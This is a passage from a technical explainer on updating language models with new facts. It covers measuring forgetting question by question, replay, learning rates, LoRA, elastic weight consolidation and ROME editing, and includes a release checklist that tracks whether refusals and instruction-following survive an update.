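Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025), in *Retaining by Doing*, found the same gap in Llama and Qwen models of up to 8 billion weights. Llama 3.1 8B, fine-tuned for a general-knowledge test on answers from a larger model, gained 11.1 points on that test but lost an average of 38.5 on other tasks. With RL it gained 14.6 and lost nothing. Fine-tuning also caused little forgetting when the model wrote new training answers at the start of each pass, which takes less compute than RL. However, the link between KL divergence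 and forgetting didn't always hold in these experiments, and Shenfeld and colleagues have no explanation for why a larger shift on the new task should harm old ones. KL divergence can warn of forgetting, but it can't replace a test of the old knowledge.

RL is also less useful for new facts than for new skills. It strengthens answers the model already gives occasionally, and a model that has never read about David Osei's appointment will almost never guess his name. A correct update also has to move the model far from its old answer on the question it changes. Going from 90% for Berg and 1% for Osei to the reverse gives a KL divergence of about 4.0 on that question, however carefully the developer trains. KL divergence is more informative on questions whose answers should stay the same, which is where the penalties used by Kaplan and colleagues and by Marek and colleagues apply.

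### Erased or only hidden

After an update, a model may give a wrong answer while its weights still hold the right one. Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) give a clear example in *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*. They trained a model on two sets of invented biographies, A and B, and then only on new people. When the answers about the new people came from the same range as those in both sets, recall of A and B declined slowly. When the new answers resembled only those in B, recall of A collapsed before the model had learned the new facts. Recall of A then partly recovered, although the model never saw A again, and finally declined permanently.

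Palit and colleagues explain this with a simplified model of memory. Each new fact shifts the model's internal state for an old question by the error on the new fact times the overlap between the two keys, as in the two-weight example. Questions about people are similar, so every new fact pushes all the old states in roughly the same direction, towards the kind of answer found in B. This shared shift hides the facts in A without mixing them up. Even when recall of A was at its lowest, the simplified model still ranked the correct answer first among A's possible answers for most of those facts.

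The recovery depends on normalisation, a step in the network that rescales the internal state to a fixed length. Because the length is fixed, a large common shift shrinks the part of the state that distinguishes one fact from another. Once the model has learned the new facts individually, the shift interferes with them, so further training reduces it and the model can recall the old facts again. However, damage specific to single facts keeps accumulating and causes the final decline. When Palit and colleagues removed the shared part of the weight change from the simplified model, recall of A returned almost completely. In a pretrained language model, removing one direction from each weight update also restored old facts.

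Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*, found a similar split with an artificial grammar. They trained a model on the whole grammar and then on text that used only some of its rules. The model soon stopped using the missing rules in its own writing, but it could still interpret them in its input and predict what came next. It kept this ability for orders of magnitude more training steps. A model trained on two languages and then fine-tuned on one behaved similarly.

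The model stopped using a rule after a time inversely proportional to the learning rate, and lost the ability to interpret the rule after a time inversely proportional to the square of the learning rate. Halving the learning rate therefore doubles the time to the first loss and quadruples the time to the second, so a slower update can finish before it does much lasting damage. Pulling the weights back towards their original values, the idea behind elastic weight consolidation, delayed or prevented the second loss.

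After an update, a model may get a question wrong because it has lost the answer or because it can no longer retrieve it. The user sees the same error either way, but a lost answer takes more work to restore. Suppose the Halden Pumps model no longer names the company's founder. The developer can ask again with a few worked examples in the prompt, or briefly train the model on some unrelated old facts. If the founder's name comes back, the weights still held it. If it doesn't, the developer may have to teach the fact again from documents. Failing these tests doesn't prove that the fact is gone, since another prompt might still bring it out.

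### Counting losses question by question

The usual check compares a model's average score before and after training, but this can miss large losses. If an update teaches a model the names of 80 new chief executives and makes it forget the names of 80 founders, the average stays the same.

*Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues, 2026) compares a model's answers to each question before and after post-training. It counts answers that turn from right to wrong as forgetting, and answers that turn from wrong to right as backward transfer. The change in the average score depends only on the difference between the two counts, so gains can hide losses. In the paper's data, the separate counts revealed considerably more forgetting than the averages did.

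Multiple-choice questions need a correction, because a model can guess right before the training and wrong after it without having forgotten anything. Harmon and colleagues assume that a model either knows an answer or picks one of the k options at random. The expected share of questions that turn from right to wrong by chance is then

F_chance = (1 − a_before) / (k − 1) × (1 − a_after)

where a_before and a_after are the two accuracies. Take 1,000 questions with four options, and a model that gets 700 right both before and after the update. Suppose 100 answers turned from right to wrong and another 100 from wrong to right. A model that guesses among four options is right once for every three misses, so the 300 wrong answers before the update suggest about 100 lucky ones. The formula expects 30% of these, or 30 questions, to turn wrong by chance. That leaves 70 questions, or 7%, as forgetting.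 The same correction applies in the other direction, so the update also has 7% backward transfer, although the average hasn't moved.

The correction is probably too small. It treats lucky guesses as no more likely than other correct answers to turn wrong after training, but a model that is still guessing will miss three in four of those questions. Guessing would then account for 75 of the 100 losses in the example, instead of 30. Harmon and colleagues found the same overall pattern in a stricter count of only the questions where repeated runs agreed. A developer with the budget should do the same, running every question several times before and after an update.

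### How much released models forget

Harmon and colleagues applied this count to nearly 30 pairs of models, each pairing a released model with the one its developers started from. The questions came from about 100 sets on subjects including science, history and logic. All figures in the table are percentages of the questions, corrected for guessing.

| Further training | Resulting model | Known before | Right to wrong | Wrong to right |
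|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continued pretraining on code | Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 60.4% | 7.6% | 6.2% |
| Continued pretraining on mathematics | Qwen2.5-Math 7B | 60.4% | 12.9% | 6.3% |
| Instruction tuning | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 54.5% | 10.8% | 11.4% |
| Reasoning, from a base model | QwQ 32B | 72.3% | 5.4% | 10.3% |
| Reasoning, small dataset | s1.1 7B | 62.1% | 7.7% | 9.1% |
| Reasoning, large mixed dataset | OpenThinker3 7B | 62.1% | 8.4% | 9.7% |
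| Reasoning, large dataset on code | Nemotron Code Reasoning 7B | 62.4% | 17.7% | 6.7% |
| Reasoning, large dataset on mathematics | OpenMath2 8B | 54.5% | 28.8% | 4.2% |

They conclude that widely used training pipelines cause far less forgetting than research on continual learning (training a model on one task after another) suggests. Most of the table supports this, but OpenMath2, in the bottom row, lost more than half of the original model's knowledge.

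Differences in training set-up help explain the disagreement. Continual-learning experiments usually train a model on a sequence of separate tasks, while commercial developers mix many kinds of data. Among the reasoning models, those trained on a mixture generally forgot less than those trained only on mathematics or code. Training on small datasets did little harm, and larger models usually forgot less than smaller ones.

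Measured forgetting also depends on how the questions are asked and the answers marked. A model trained on code may answer a history question with a program, and an automatic marker that expects the letter B will count this as a loss. Harmon and colleagues measured much more forgetting in the coding models when they tested them without worked examples. For one mathematics model, using a language model instead of a fixed text pattern to find the answer in the output also reduced the apparent loss. Less careful earlier experiments would have counted knowledge the models still had as forgotten. Counting question by question can't explain the lower figures, since it detects more forgetting than averages do.

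Part of the disagreement is about labels. Harmon and colleagues list *An Empirical Study of Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs During Continual Fine-tuning* as an example of high forgetting, with a drop of about 10% on a general-knowledge test, although they define losses of 10% to 20% as moderate and those below 10% as low. A "low" loss is not always harmless either. Qwen2.5-Coder's 7.6% loss equals about one in eight of the questions that the original model could answer.

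They also found no consistent difference between fine-tuning and RL, which seems to contradict Shenfeld and colleagues and Chen and colleagues. But the released models also differed in data, size and starting point, which could easily hide an effect of the method. The controlled experiments used the same prompts for both methods, so they are better evidence that RL causes less forgetting. The survey shows that in practice the choice of data can matter more than the method.

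The table is only partly reassuring for someone who wants to update a model with news. A dataset of a few thousand texts about new appointments has the advantage of being small but the drawback of being narrow. The next section covers forgetting rates for updates on newer web text.

### Refusals and other trained behaviour

New training can also weaken a model's earlier training to follow instructions, keep to a format and refuse dangerous requests. The coding models that answered history questions with programs had become worse at following instructions. The Nemotron model sometimes gave a number when told to give the letter of an option, and Qwen2.5-Math-Instruct sometimes produced random text in several languages.

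Evidence on refusals is harder to interpret. In the Safety/Truth category reported by Harmon and colleagues, OpenThinker3 7B lost 8.7% of the questions and gained 7.5%, while OpenMath2 lost 19.5% and gained 4.0%. But the questions are multiple-choice, on subjects such as moral disputes, business ethics and common misconceptions, and a model can pick the right option on these and still help with a dangerous request. Harmon and colleagues also left this category out for base models, because the worked examples that such models need would influence the behaviour being tested.

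Chen and colleagues included two sets of safety tests, WildJailbreak and WildGuardTest, among the tasks that a model might forget. They chose them because *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!* (Qi, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) had found that even harmless training examples can weaken a model's refusals. The main figures average the safety tests with mathematics and other subjects, so the 38.5-point loss in Llama 3.1 8B doesn't measure how much of its safety training survived.

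The two timescales that Luo and colleagues measured suggest that refusals may be fragile. Training a model to refuse suppresses an answer without necessarily removing the knowledge behind it, so later training may only have to undo the suppression. However, they didn't test refusals, and results from an artificial grammar may not carry over to a commercial chatbot.

A developer can measure the loss of refusals in the same way as the loss of facts. The developer gives the model the same set of requests before and after the update, some dangerous and some harmless but similar in wording. The developer then separately counts the dangerous requests that the model used to refuse and now answers, and the harmless ones that it used to answer and now refuses. The overall refusal rate could stay the same even if both counts rose.

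## How to update a model on newer text

To put newer text into a model's weights, a developer works through seven steps:

1. Choose the new text.
2. Set the learning rate.
3. Decide how much old text to replay.
4. Choose between training all the weights and training a small added set (LoRA).
5. Repeat the later training stages, which teach the model to follow instructions.
6. Test the result against the current model.
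7. Keep the current model ready in case the new one fails.

*Time-Incremental Continued Pretraining of LLMs*, from September 2026, covers most of these steps in one set of experiments.

### What one update achieved

Öncel, Ali and colleagues continued training six open models, each with 1 to 8 billion weights, on web pages collected after the models' cutoffs. Five of the models had a cutoff of December 2023, and their new pages dated from March 2024 to June 2025. The researchers tested the models on Daily Oracle, the benchmark of questions generated from daily news, and split the questions at each model's cutoff. They scored the answers with macro-F1, which runs from 0 to 1 like accuracy but gives each possible answer equal weight, so a model can't do well by always saying yes. Before the update, the models scored between 0.46 and 0.56 on questions from after their cutoffs.

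| Model | Original training tokens per weight | Change on questions after the cutoff | Change on questions before the cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo2 7B | 555 | +0.09 | +0.06 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1,870 | +0.02 | 0.00 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 2,000 | +0.07 | +0.04 |
| OLMo2 1B | 2,740 | +0.05 | +0.05 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 2,800 | +0.04 | +0.02 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 7,260 | −0.01 | −0.01 |

Öncel and colleagues count five of the six models as improving on both sides of the cutoff, although Llama 3.1 8B's gain on the earlier period rounds to zero. When they trained two of the models a second time, scores differed by up to 0.015, so the smallest changes in the table mean little. The average score on thirteen standard tests of general ability, including science, arithmetic and common sense, stayed within 0.01 of its starting value for every model.

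Except for Llama 3.1 8B, models that had already been trained on more text relative to their size gained less. This fits Marek and colleagues' finding that a model trained close to its capacity can't absorb new material without overwriting old. But six models are too few to rule out chance, and they also differ in design and training data.

Some of the improvement probably doesn't come from learning new facts. Only about 1% of the Daily Oracle questions came from articles in the training text, but when Öncel and colleagues wrote extra questions from articles in that text, the models improved by about the same amount. They take this as evidence that the models had not simply memorised pages. It also suggests that reading an article once did little to teach a model its details. In another test, where every question came from a page published after the last training page, scores still rose by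 0.028 on average, compared with 0.043 on the ordinary after-cutoff questions. A model can improve on such questions by knowing the recent background or handling the question format better.

The results therefore show that a broad update can be modestly useful and do little harm, but not that one pass over a web crawl will teach a model a particular fact, such as that David Osei runs Halden Pumps. To teach a fact like that, the developer should add the rewordings and questions described earlier.

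### The price of each gain

The averages hide a good deal of movement in both directions. Öncel and colleagues counted forgetting question by question, as Harmon and colleagues did, and call the share of all questions that turn from wrong to right acquisition. They plotted 191 pairs of these rates from runs with different models, texts and settings, and fitted a line:

forgetting = 0.60 × acquisition + 0.025

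If 20% of all answers change from wrong to right, the line predicts that 0.60 × 20 + 2.5 = 14.5% change from right to wrong, for a net gain of 5.5 points. If fewer than 6.25% change from wrong to right, the predicted losses exceed the gains. Of the actual runs, 82% gained more correct answers than they lost, and individual runs varied widely around the line.

These rates include lucky guesses. If a model gets 60% of true/false questions right both before and after an update, the correction that Harmon and colleagues use predicts that 0.4 × 0.4 = 16% of its answers will turn wrong through guessing alone. Five of the six models started near 60% on the earlier true/false questions, and none of the six went from right to wrong on more than 13.1% of them. Much of the apparent trade-off may therefore come from changed guesses, and the models could have lost well under 0.6 facts per fact gained.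 The net gain is the safer figure for planning because random changes in guesses mostly cancel out.

### Choosing the text

A small, carefully filtered collection did nearly as well as a large one. The new pages came from FineWeb-Edu, a set of web pages rated by a filter for educational value. Öncel and colleagues compared 6 billion tokens of highly rated pages with 40 billion tokens chosen by a looser standard. Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 1B scored the same with either set, while OLMo2 1B rose from 0.49 to 0.51 with the larger one. Training Gemma on the smaller set about seven times barely helped.

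A filter that selects educational text suits general knowledge, but it may discard short announcements of new appointments or prices. A developer who needs those announcements should check a sample of what the filter removes.

Removing duplicates carries a similar risk. A company profile may stay the same for years except for the chief executive's name, and software that deletes pages resembling older ones would delete the updated profile. For this reason, *TiC-LM* (Li, Armandpour and colleagues, 2025), a study of monthly updates, removed duplicates only within each month.

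The overlap between old and new crawls also helps explain why the models forgot so little. Only 30% to 40% of the web addresses in the new crawls had never appeared in an earlier one. The rest had been crawled before, and often led to pages that existed before the model's cutoff. Öncel and colleagues argue that these pages act as replay by repeating old knowledge alongside the new. They did not test this by removing the repeated pages, partly because most developers keep their training data secret.

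A private collection has no such overlap. If Halden Pumps trains a model on its manuals, contracts and minutes, nothing in that text will help the model retain what it learned about chemistry or European history. The company can't assume that its update will be as harmless as one on a fresh web crawl, so it has to add old material deliberately.

### Setting the learning rate

Developers usually lower the learning rate to a small value by the end of pretraining. A model that continues training at that rate adapts slowly, so they raise the rate at the start of the update and then lower it again. In the six-model experiments, the rate rose over the first 500 steps and then fell to a tenth of its peak.

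Öncel and colleagues tried nine peak learning rates on Gemma 3 1B, from 0.000001 to 0.0003. The average Daily Oracle score rose from 0.46 to a maximum of 0.51 at 0.00003 (3e-5), then dropped to 0.45 at the highest rate. On the thirteen general tests, however, the highest rate gave the best average, 0.52 compared with 0.46 at the start. The best rate for general ability was therefore about ten times the best rate for facts.

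The recommended learning rate when facts matter most is near 3e-5, but that figure comes from Gemma alone. OLMo2 1B's score rose from 0.45 to 0.50 at 1e-6 but fell to 0.44 at 2.6e-5. Llama 3.2 3B did best between 3e-6 and 5e-6, and Llama 3.2 1B got worse with every increase in the rate. Copying the recommended rate could therefore turn a useful update into a harmful one. It is safer to try several rates from 1e-6 to 3e-5 in short runs and compare the results on questions kept out of training. Short runs are informative because, in both models tracked during training, scores levelled off within the first third.

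The best learning rate depends on the size of the update. In *Simple and Scalable Strategies to Continually Pre-train Large Language Models*, Ibrahim, Thérien and colleagues (2024) updated models on hundreds of billions of tokens and recommended returning to roughly the peak rate of the original pretraining. Li and colleagues' monthly updates were far smaller, and the best peak rate for them was one-thirtieth of the original.

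### How much old text to replay

Ibrahim and colleagues also provided the best-known early figures for replay. They updated a 405-million-weight model on a second English web collection with 5% replay, and on German text with 25%. Both updated models matched one trained from scratch on the old and new text together, using a fraction of the computation. The English update also worked on a model with 10 billion weights. Other developers have used more replay. DeepSeek, for example, used 30% in a 6-trillion-token update that improved its model's coding. These figures give a starting point of about 5% replay for text that resembles the original training data and 25% or more for text that doesn't.

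Li and colleagues tested the effect of a decade of monthly updates. They trained a model with 3 billion weights on web pages from May 2013, then updated it on each of the next 113 monthly crawls, up to July 2024. They used 110 billion tokens from the first month and about 3 billion from each later one. For comparison, they trained seven models from scratch, one for roughly every two years of the period. Together, these seven took 2.6 times as much computation as the updated model.

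The table gives the difference in average log-perplexity between each method and a model trained from scratch on all the months. Lower is better, and a value of 0.082 means the method's perplexity is about 8.5% higher.

| Method | Text from earlier months | Text from the current month |
|---|---|---|
| New text only | 0.082 | −0.011 |
| Half new text, half replay | 0.007 | 0.007 |
| The same, with a lower peak learning rate each month | −0.002 | 0.016 |
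| Equal amounts from every month so far | 0.001 | 0.044 |
| Retraining every two years | −0.003 | 0.037 |

Training each update on half old and half new text, with a falling learning rate, worked about as well on old text as retraining the model every two years. It worked better on current text, because the retrained model is out of date for most of the time between retrainings. Giving every month of text an equal share of the training data worked less well, and by the last update less than 1% of that data was new.

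The right share of replayed text also depends on how fast a subject changes. Replay helped with mathematics questions and with the documentation of NumPy, a long-established programming library. It hurt on the documentation of PyTorch, a newer library, and on Stack Overflow, a site for programming questions. Much of the replayed text dated from before PyTorch existed. Replaying old text can also bring back outdated facts. If years of replayed pages name Anna Berg as the current chief executive of Halden Pumps, they work against the update, so the developer should remove them or add dates.

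These results seem to conflict with the six-model experiments, where models forgot little without deliberate replay. Monthly crawls revisit old pages too, yet the model trained only on new text became clearly worse at predicting older pages. This is partly because perplexity on a web page also depends on wording and formatting, which change over the years. When Li and colleagues tested models only on the names in Wikipedia articles, those without replay still did well, even on facts that had not changed. Their scores for a given month often peaked years after they had trained on that month's crawl. Later pages evidently repeat many older facts, as Öncel and colleagues suppose.

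The evidence on repeated factual updates covers a much shorter sequence of updates. Öncel and colleagues split their new text into three half-year periods and trained Llama 3.2 3B on them one after another. Its score on questions from before 2024 went from 0.536 to 0.535. On questions from the first half of 2025, it rose from 0.507 to 0.589, almost exactly what a single update on all the text achieved. Losses did not build up over three rounds, but the experiment does not show whether they would over twelve, the number of rounds in a year of monthly updates.

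### Choosing which old text to replay and when

Ordinary replay picks old passages at random and keeps their share of the training data constant. Much of this replay uses passages the model still predicts well. Several methods published in 2026 try to target replay better.

*Replay on Demand* (Thede, Chen and colleagues, 2026) scores old and new passages and trains on the highest-scoring ones at each step. An old passage's score is its current loss minus its loss under the original model, which measures how much the model has forgotten. A new passage's score is its current loss minus its loss under a copy trained only on the new text, which measures how much the model still has to learn. For example, an old passage whose loss has risen from 1.5 to 1.9 scores 0.4. It is chosen ahead of a new passage that scores 0.3 because its loss is 2.1 under the current model and 1.8 under the copy. At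 the start, the model has forgotten nothing, so it trains almost entirely on new text. In the experiments, the share of old passages grew to between 19% and 32% by the end.

On legal text, the method cut the rise in loss on general text by 43% compared with a fixed 10% of replay, while the model learned the new material equally well. The average fall on general-ability tests shrank from 6.7 points to 4.9. The advantage was less clear against a larger fixed share. When a 35-billion-weight Qwen model was updated on German, it lost 4.4 points on those tests with 32% random replay and 5.0 with the new method. The method's main benefit is that the developer doesn't have to search for the right share. But the developer has to train the specialised copy first and score twice as many passages as the model trains on. A smaller model can do that work, as a 4-billion-weight one did for the 35-billion-weight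 model.

Atreya, Batra and colleagues (2026), in *When to Review*, use a review schedule from flashcard software to decide when a model trains on each passage again. If the model predicts a passage fairly well every time, the passage returns at intervals of 1, 6, 15 and then 38 training steps. If the model predicts it badly, the interval resets to 1. Old and new passages both follow this schedule, and old ones make up at most 20% of each step.

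They updated Llama 3.2 3B Instruct on changes to Wikipedia articles. Accuracy on old Wikipedia questions fell from 50.2% to 43.0% without replay and to 46.2% with random replay, but rose to 51.6% with the timetable. Accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school math word problems, fell much further, from 77.6% to 38.8% without replay and to 6.8% with random replay, but only to 76.7% with the timetable. Training with the timetable took about 15% longer than training without replay.

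These mathematics results don't establish that random replay is dangerous, because they come from one training run per method and contradict the larger experiments by Ibrahim and colleagues and Li and colleagues. The choice of old text may have contributed to them, as it did when Marek and colleagues trained a Llama model to predict another developer's text. The results for a smaller model are harder still to interpret. Its accuracy on old questions was 49.6% with 20% replay but only 23.4% with 35%, below the 25% expected from guessing among four options, so it may have been failing to answer in the required form.

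*FOREVER* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) times the replay of old examples by how far the model's weights have moved. The method adds up the size of every weight change and defines one "day" as the total over the first 24 steps. It replays old examples after 1, 2, 4, 7, 15 and 30 days, so replay comes after fewer steps when the weights are changing quickly. During each replay, a penalty also holds the weights near their earlier values, and the penalty is stronger when the weights have been changing quickly.

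With only 2% of the old examples stored for replay, a small Qwen model averaged 61.5% over three sets of tasks learned in sequence. It averaged 30.5% without replay, 54.8% with replay at fixed intervals, and 60.3% with an earlier method based on the same human forgetting curve. Training on all the tasks together gave 67.8%. Most of the benefit came from using any replay at all. The tasks were ones such as text classification, so the results are weak evidence about dated facts.

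For a first update, random replay is the sensible default, with the share of replayed text chosen in short trial runs. Scheduling is worth the extra work if those runs show that performance drops much more on some subjects than on others. A developer without the original training data can have the model generate replay text, as described in the previous section.

### Training all the weights or using LoRA

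LoRA, or low-rank adaptation, leaves the original weights fixed and learns a correction to them. For a table of weights W, the model uses

W′ = W + (α / r) B A

where B and A are two thin tables and the training adjusts only those. The rank r is the width of B and the height of A, and α sets the strength of the correction. If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds 16.8 million numbers. At rank 128, B and A together hold about 1 million, or 6% as many.

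At a high enough rank, LoRA learned about as much as full training. On after-cutoff questions, Llama 3.2 3B started at 0.484 and reached 0.540 with full training, 0.525 with LoRA at rank 128 and 0.534 at rank 256. With Gemma 3 1B, rank 32 fell short of full training and rank 128 matched it. The best LoRA run on Gemma used a peak learning rate of 3e-4, ten times the best rate for full training, so a developer who switches methods has to tune the learning rate again. LoRA saved memory but not time, because every token still passes through all the original weights. Öncel and colleagues recommend a rank of at least 128 for developers short of memory.

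Many developers also choose LoRA because they believe it forgets less than full training. *Optimizer-Model Consistency* (Liu, Wang and Zhang, 2026) shows that this depends on which learning rates are compared. Earlier work compared each method at the rate where it learned most, and found that LoRA forgot less. Liu and colleagues compared the two over a range of rates. For every LoRA result with GPT-2, they found a full-training result that had learned at least as much and forgotten less. Full training had the same advantage with a 7-billion-weight Llama 2 model trained on mathematics. Full training had to use the same optimizer (the rule for turning gradients into weight changes) as the original pretraining.

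In the mathematics experiment by Marek and colleagues, LoRA also learned less than full training and forgot more. Sawada and Goyal (2026), in *Maximizing Capacity Utilization of LoRA Adapters for Mitigating the Learning-Forgetting Trade-off*, found that LoRA corrections often use far fewer independent directions than their rank allows, which may explain this result. A training penalty that spreads the correction over more directions reduced the damage to predictions on Wikipedia text at every rank from 16 up.

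These three comparisons used instruction data, mathematics or mixed subjects instead of fresh news, so they don't overturn the news experiments, in which LoRA closely matched full training. But they do remove one reason for choosing LoRA, leaving its lower memory use and the ease of removing the correction later.

### Repeating the later training stages

The six-model experiments above used base models, which have not had fine-tuning or preference training. Öncel and colleagues fine-tuned and preference-trained two models, with and without updating them first, and measured their average accuracy on Daily Oracle.

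| Model | After instruction training, without / with update | After preference training, without / with update |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo2 7B | 48% / 53% | 48% / 54% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 51% / 54% | 53% / 54% |

The gains from the update lasted in OLMo2, but after preference training Llama kept only a small advantage. When the update used a lower learning rate, the updated Llama finished slightly behind the version that wasn't updated. Two models are too few to tell which outcome is typical. Because gains in the base model may not last, developers have to test the finished chatbot.

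A company that downloads an open model usually can't repeat these stages, because it lacks the data or the money. Training the finished chatbot directly on raw text is risky, as the mathematics scores in *When to Review* show. *Rethinking Full-Weight LoRA with Domain and Task Adapter Scaling for Question Answering* (2026) describes two ways to avoid it. In Shadow-FT, the developer trains the base model and adds the resulting weight change to the chatbot. In Chat Vector, the developer updates the base model and then adds the difference between the original chatbot and the original base model. With full training, both give the same weights:

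chatbot + (updated base − base) = updated base + (chatbot − base)

Both sums rely on the base model and the chatbot having very similar weights, so that a change learned in one still works in the other. The developer also needs the base model, and *IKnow* (2025) points out that many companies don't release theirs, for safety reasons. It instead proposes training the chatbot on the new text rewritten as instructions and responses, so that the training stays in the format the chatbot needs.

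### Rollback and the checks that should stop a release

Before testing the new model, the developer should save the old one with its settings and its answers to the test questions. With LoRA, the old model is easy to restore exactly, because the original weights never change and the developer only has to remove the correction. If the developer merges the correction into the weights and trains further, restoring the old model requires a complete copy of it. Going back also brings back outdated facts, so the developer needs another way to supply urgent updates, such as a document placed in the context window.

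The tests should cover subjects unrelated to the new text. In the Wikipedia update without replay, accuracy on old Wikipedia questions fell by 7 points, while accuracy on school mathematics halved. A developer who tested only encyclopaedia knowledge would have missed the worst damage. An average over many tests can also hide losses. OLMo2 7B's average over thirteen tests was the same before and after its update, but it had lost 4 points in arithmetic and 6 in common sense and gained 5 on a reading test.

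The test also needs enough questions to distinguish a real gain from chance. In the worked example, a test of 1,000 questions gave 200 gains and 145 losses, a net gain of 55. The chance error in the difference is about the square root of the total gains and losses, or 19 questions, so the net gain is very unlikely to be luck. With only 100 questions, the same rates give a net gain of about 5 or 6 and a chance error of about 6, so the gain could be luck.

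No study has established safe limits for these losses. The developer should set limits before training, because they may be tempted to loosen them to justify a finished model, and should apply them to the complete chatbot.

| Check | What to compare | Stop the release if |
|---|---|---|
| New facts | Answers to several types of question kept out of training | The gain is no larger than the difference between repeat runs |
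| Replaced facts | Answers about today and about earlier dates | The model still names Berg as the current chief executive, or names Osei for 2025 |
| Old facts | Answers that turned from right to wrong, corrected for guessing | Losses exceed the limit, even if the average rose |
| Broad skills | Each test of mathematics, code, reasoning and language separately | Any single score falls below its limit |
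| Instructions | The same tasks, with required formats | The model ignores more of the instructions than before |
| Refusals | The same dangerous and harmless requests | The model answers more dangerous requests, or refuses many more harmless ones |
| Rollback | The restored old model's answers and its stored ones | The answers differ by more than normal variation, or restoring it takes too long |

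## Methods that confine an update to part of the model

Ordinary training on new text, with or without replay, can change any weight, including those that old knowledge depends on. Another approach is to add the new knowledge where it disturbs little else, by holding the important weights in place, rewriting one small part of the model, or putting the new facts into weights set aside for them. A developer can even change the weights for a single question and then change them back.

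There is no public evidence that any deployed product uses these methods, and nearly all the experiments on them involve models with 8 billion weights or fewer.

### Elastic weight consolidation

Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016), in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, introduced elastic weight consolidation (EWC). After a network has learned task A, the developer records the value of every weight and estimates how much task A depends on it. Training on task B then minimises

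L(θ) = L_B(θ) + Σᵢ (λ/2) Fᵢ (θᵢ − θ*ᵢ)²

where L_B is the loss on task B, θᵢ is the current value of weight i and θ*ᵢ is its value after task A. The added term acts like a spring that pulls each weight back towards its old value. Fᵢ sets the stiffness of each spring, and λ scales them all.

F stands for Fisher information, which is large if a small change in the weight would noticeably change the model's predictions. *A continually expandable foundation model for brain MRI* (2026) gives a common way to calculate it, which is to square the gradient of the log-probability of each correct answer with respect to the weight, then average the squares over the old data.

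In the earlier two-weight example, plain training on a new fact with key (0.6, 0.8) and value −1 moved the weights from (1, 0) to (0.04, −1.28) and made the old answer wrong. That answer depends only on the first weight, so F is 1 for the first weight and 0 for the second. With EWC, the first weight stays at 1 and the second moves freely to −2. The old answer is therefore preserved, and the new one is correct because 0.6 × 1 − 0.8 × 2 = −1. The second weight moves further than it did in plain training because the first no longer contributes to the correction.

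Protecting both weights equally doesn't work. With F = 1 for each and λ = 1, training ends at (0.52, −0.64). The old answer is then 0.52 instead of 1, and the new one is −0.2 instead of −1.

Kirkpatrick and colleagues trained a network to read handwritten digits, then the same digits with their pixels shuffled in a fixed way, then with another shuffle. Ordinary training made the network forget the earlier tasks. Holding every weight equally close to its old value preserved the first task fairly well but kept the network from learning the next one properly. With elastic weight consolidation (EWC), the network learned each new task and kept the old ones. They also trained a network on ten Atari games in turn, counting human-level play as 1 point per game. Without EWC the total never reached 1 out of 10, while with EWC the network learned to play several games.

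EWC has not become a standard way to update large language models. *Beyond Static Models*, a survey by Chen and colleagues, sorts methods for continued pretraining into replay, data augmentation, changes to the training process and changes to the architecture, with no category for penalties like EWC. Storage is unlikely to be the reason, because a developer able to train a model with 8 billion weights can afford to store the old values and the Fisher values, which add 16 billion numbers, or 32 gigabytes at two bytes each.

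A more likely reason is that "task A" for a language model is everything it learned in pretraining. Most weights probably matter to some of that, so few are free to change. EWC also penalises changes to each weight separately. If an old answer depends only on the sum of two weights, raising one and lowering the other by the same amount leaves the answer unchanged, but EWC penalises both changes. Penalising changes to the model's predictions, as Kaplan and colleagues and Marek and colleagues did, avoids this problem.

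Behrouz, Hashemi and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Need Sleep*, ran EWC on Llama models with 3 and 8 billion weights as a baseline for sorting text into a growing number of categories. Their own method was more accurate.

### ROME: rewriting one fact

Knowledge editing calculates a weight change for a particular fact instead of training the model on documents. The best-known method is Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), which Meng, Bau and colleagues introduced in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022).

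Each layer of a language model has an attention part, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward part, which processes each token separately. To find which parts recall a fact, Meng and colleagues ran GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion weights, on prompts such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", which it completes with "Seattle". They then added random noise to the subject's name, which usually stopped the model from giving that answer. Keeping the noise, they restored a single internal state to its original value and measured how much this raised the probability of the original answer.

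Over 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring one state in the middle of the network, at the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 of those points. The feed-forward parts contributed far more to this recovery than attention did.

ROME therefore treats a middle feed-forward part as the kind of table described earlier, in which weights W turn a key k into a value v. To make "Space Needle" lead to Paris, it needs a key k* for the subject and a value v* for the new answer:

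1. Feed the model the subject's name after about 50 short random openings, and average the keys that the last token produces. This gives k*.
2. Search for an output at that point that makes the model answer "Paris". A penalty discourages outputs that change how the model completes "Space Needle is a". This gives v*.
3. Find the new table Ŵ that fits the old keys K and values V as closely as possible while storing the new fact exactly:

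minimise ‖ŴK − V‖ subject to Ŵk* = v*

The solution is

Ŵ = W + Λ (C⁻¹k*)ᵀ, with Λ = (v* − Wk*) / ((C⁻¹k*)ᵀk*)

The numerator of Λ is the difference between the value the table should give and its current value. C = KKᵀ describes which directions the existing keys use most, and Meng and colleagues estimated it from Wikipedia text. Multiplying by the inverse of C puts most of the change in directions that other keys rarely use. If existing keys in the two-weight example use the first direction 100 times as heavily as the second, the formula moves the weights to about (0.985, −1.989). The new answer is then exactly −1, and the old one is 0.985, compared with 0.04 after plain training.

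On a set of 10,000 question-and-answer facts, ROME raised the share of correct answers to the edited questions from 22.2% to 99.8%. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) reports surprising differences between the places that causal tracing picks out and the places where editing works, so ROME's success doesn't prove that tracing finds where a fact is stored.

### MEMIT: thousands of facts at once

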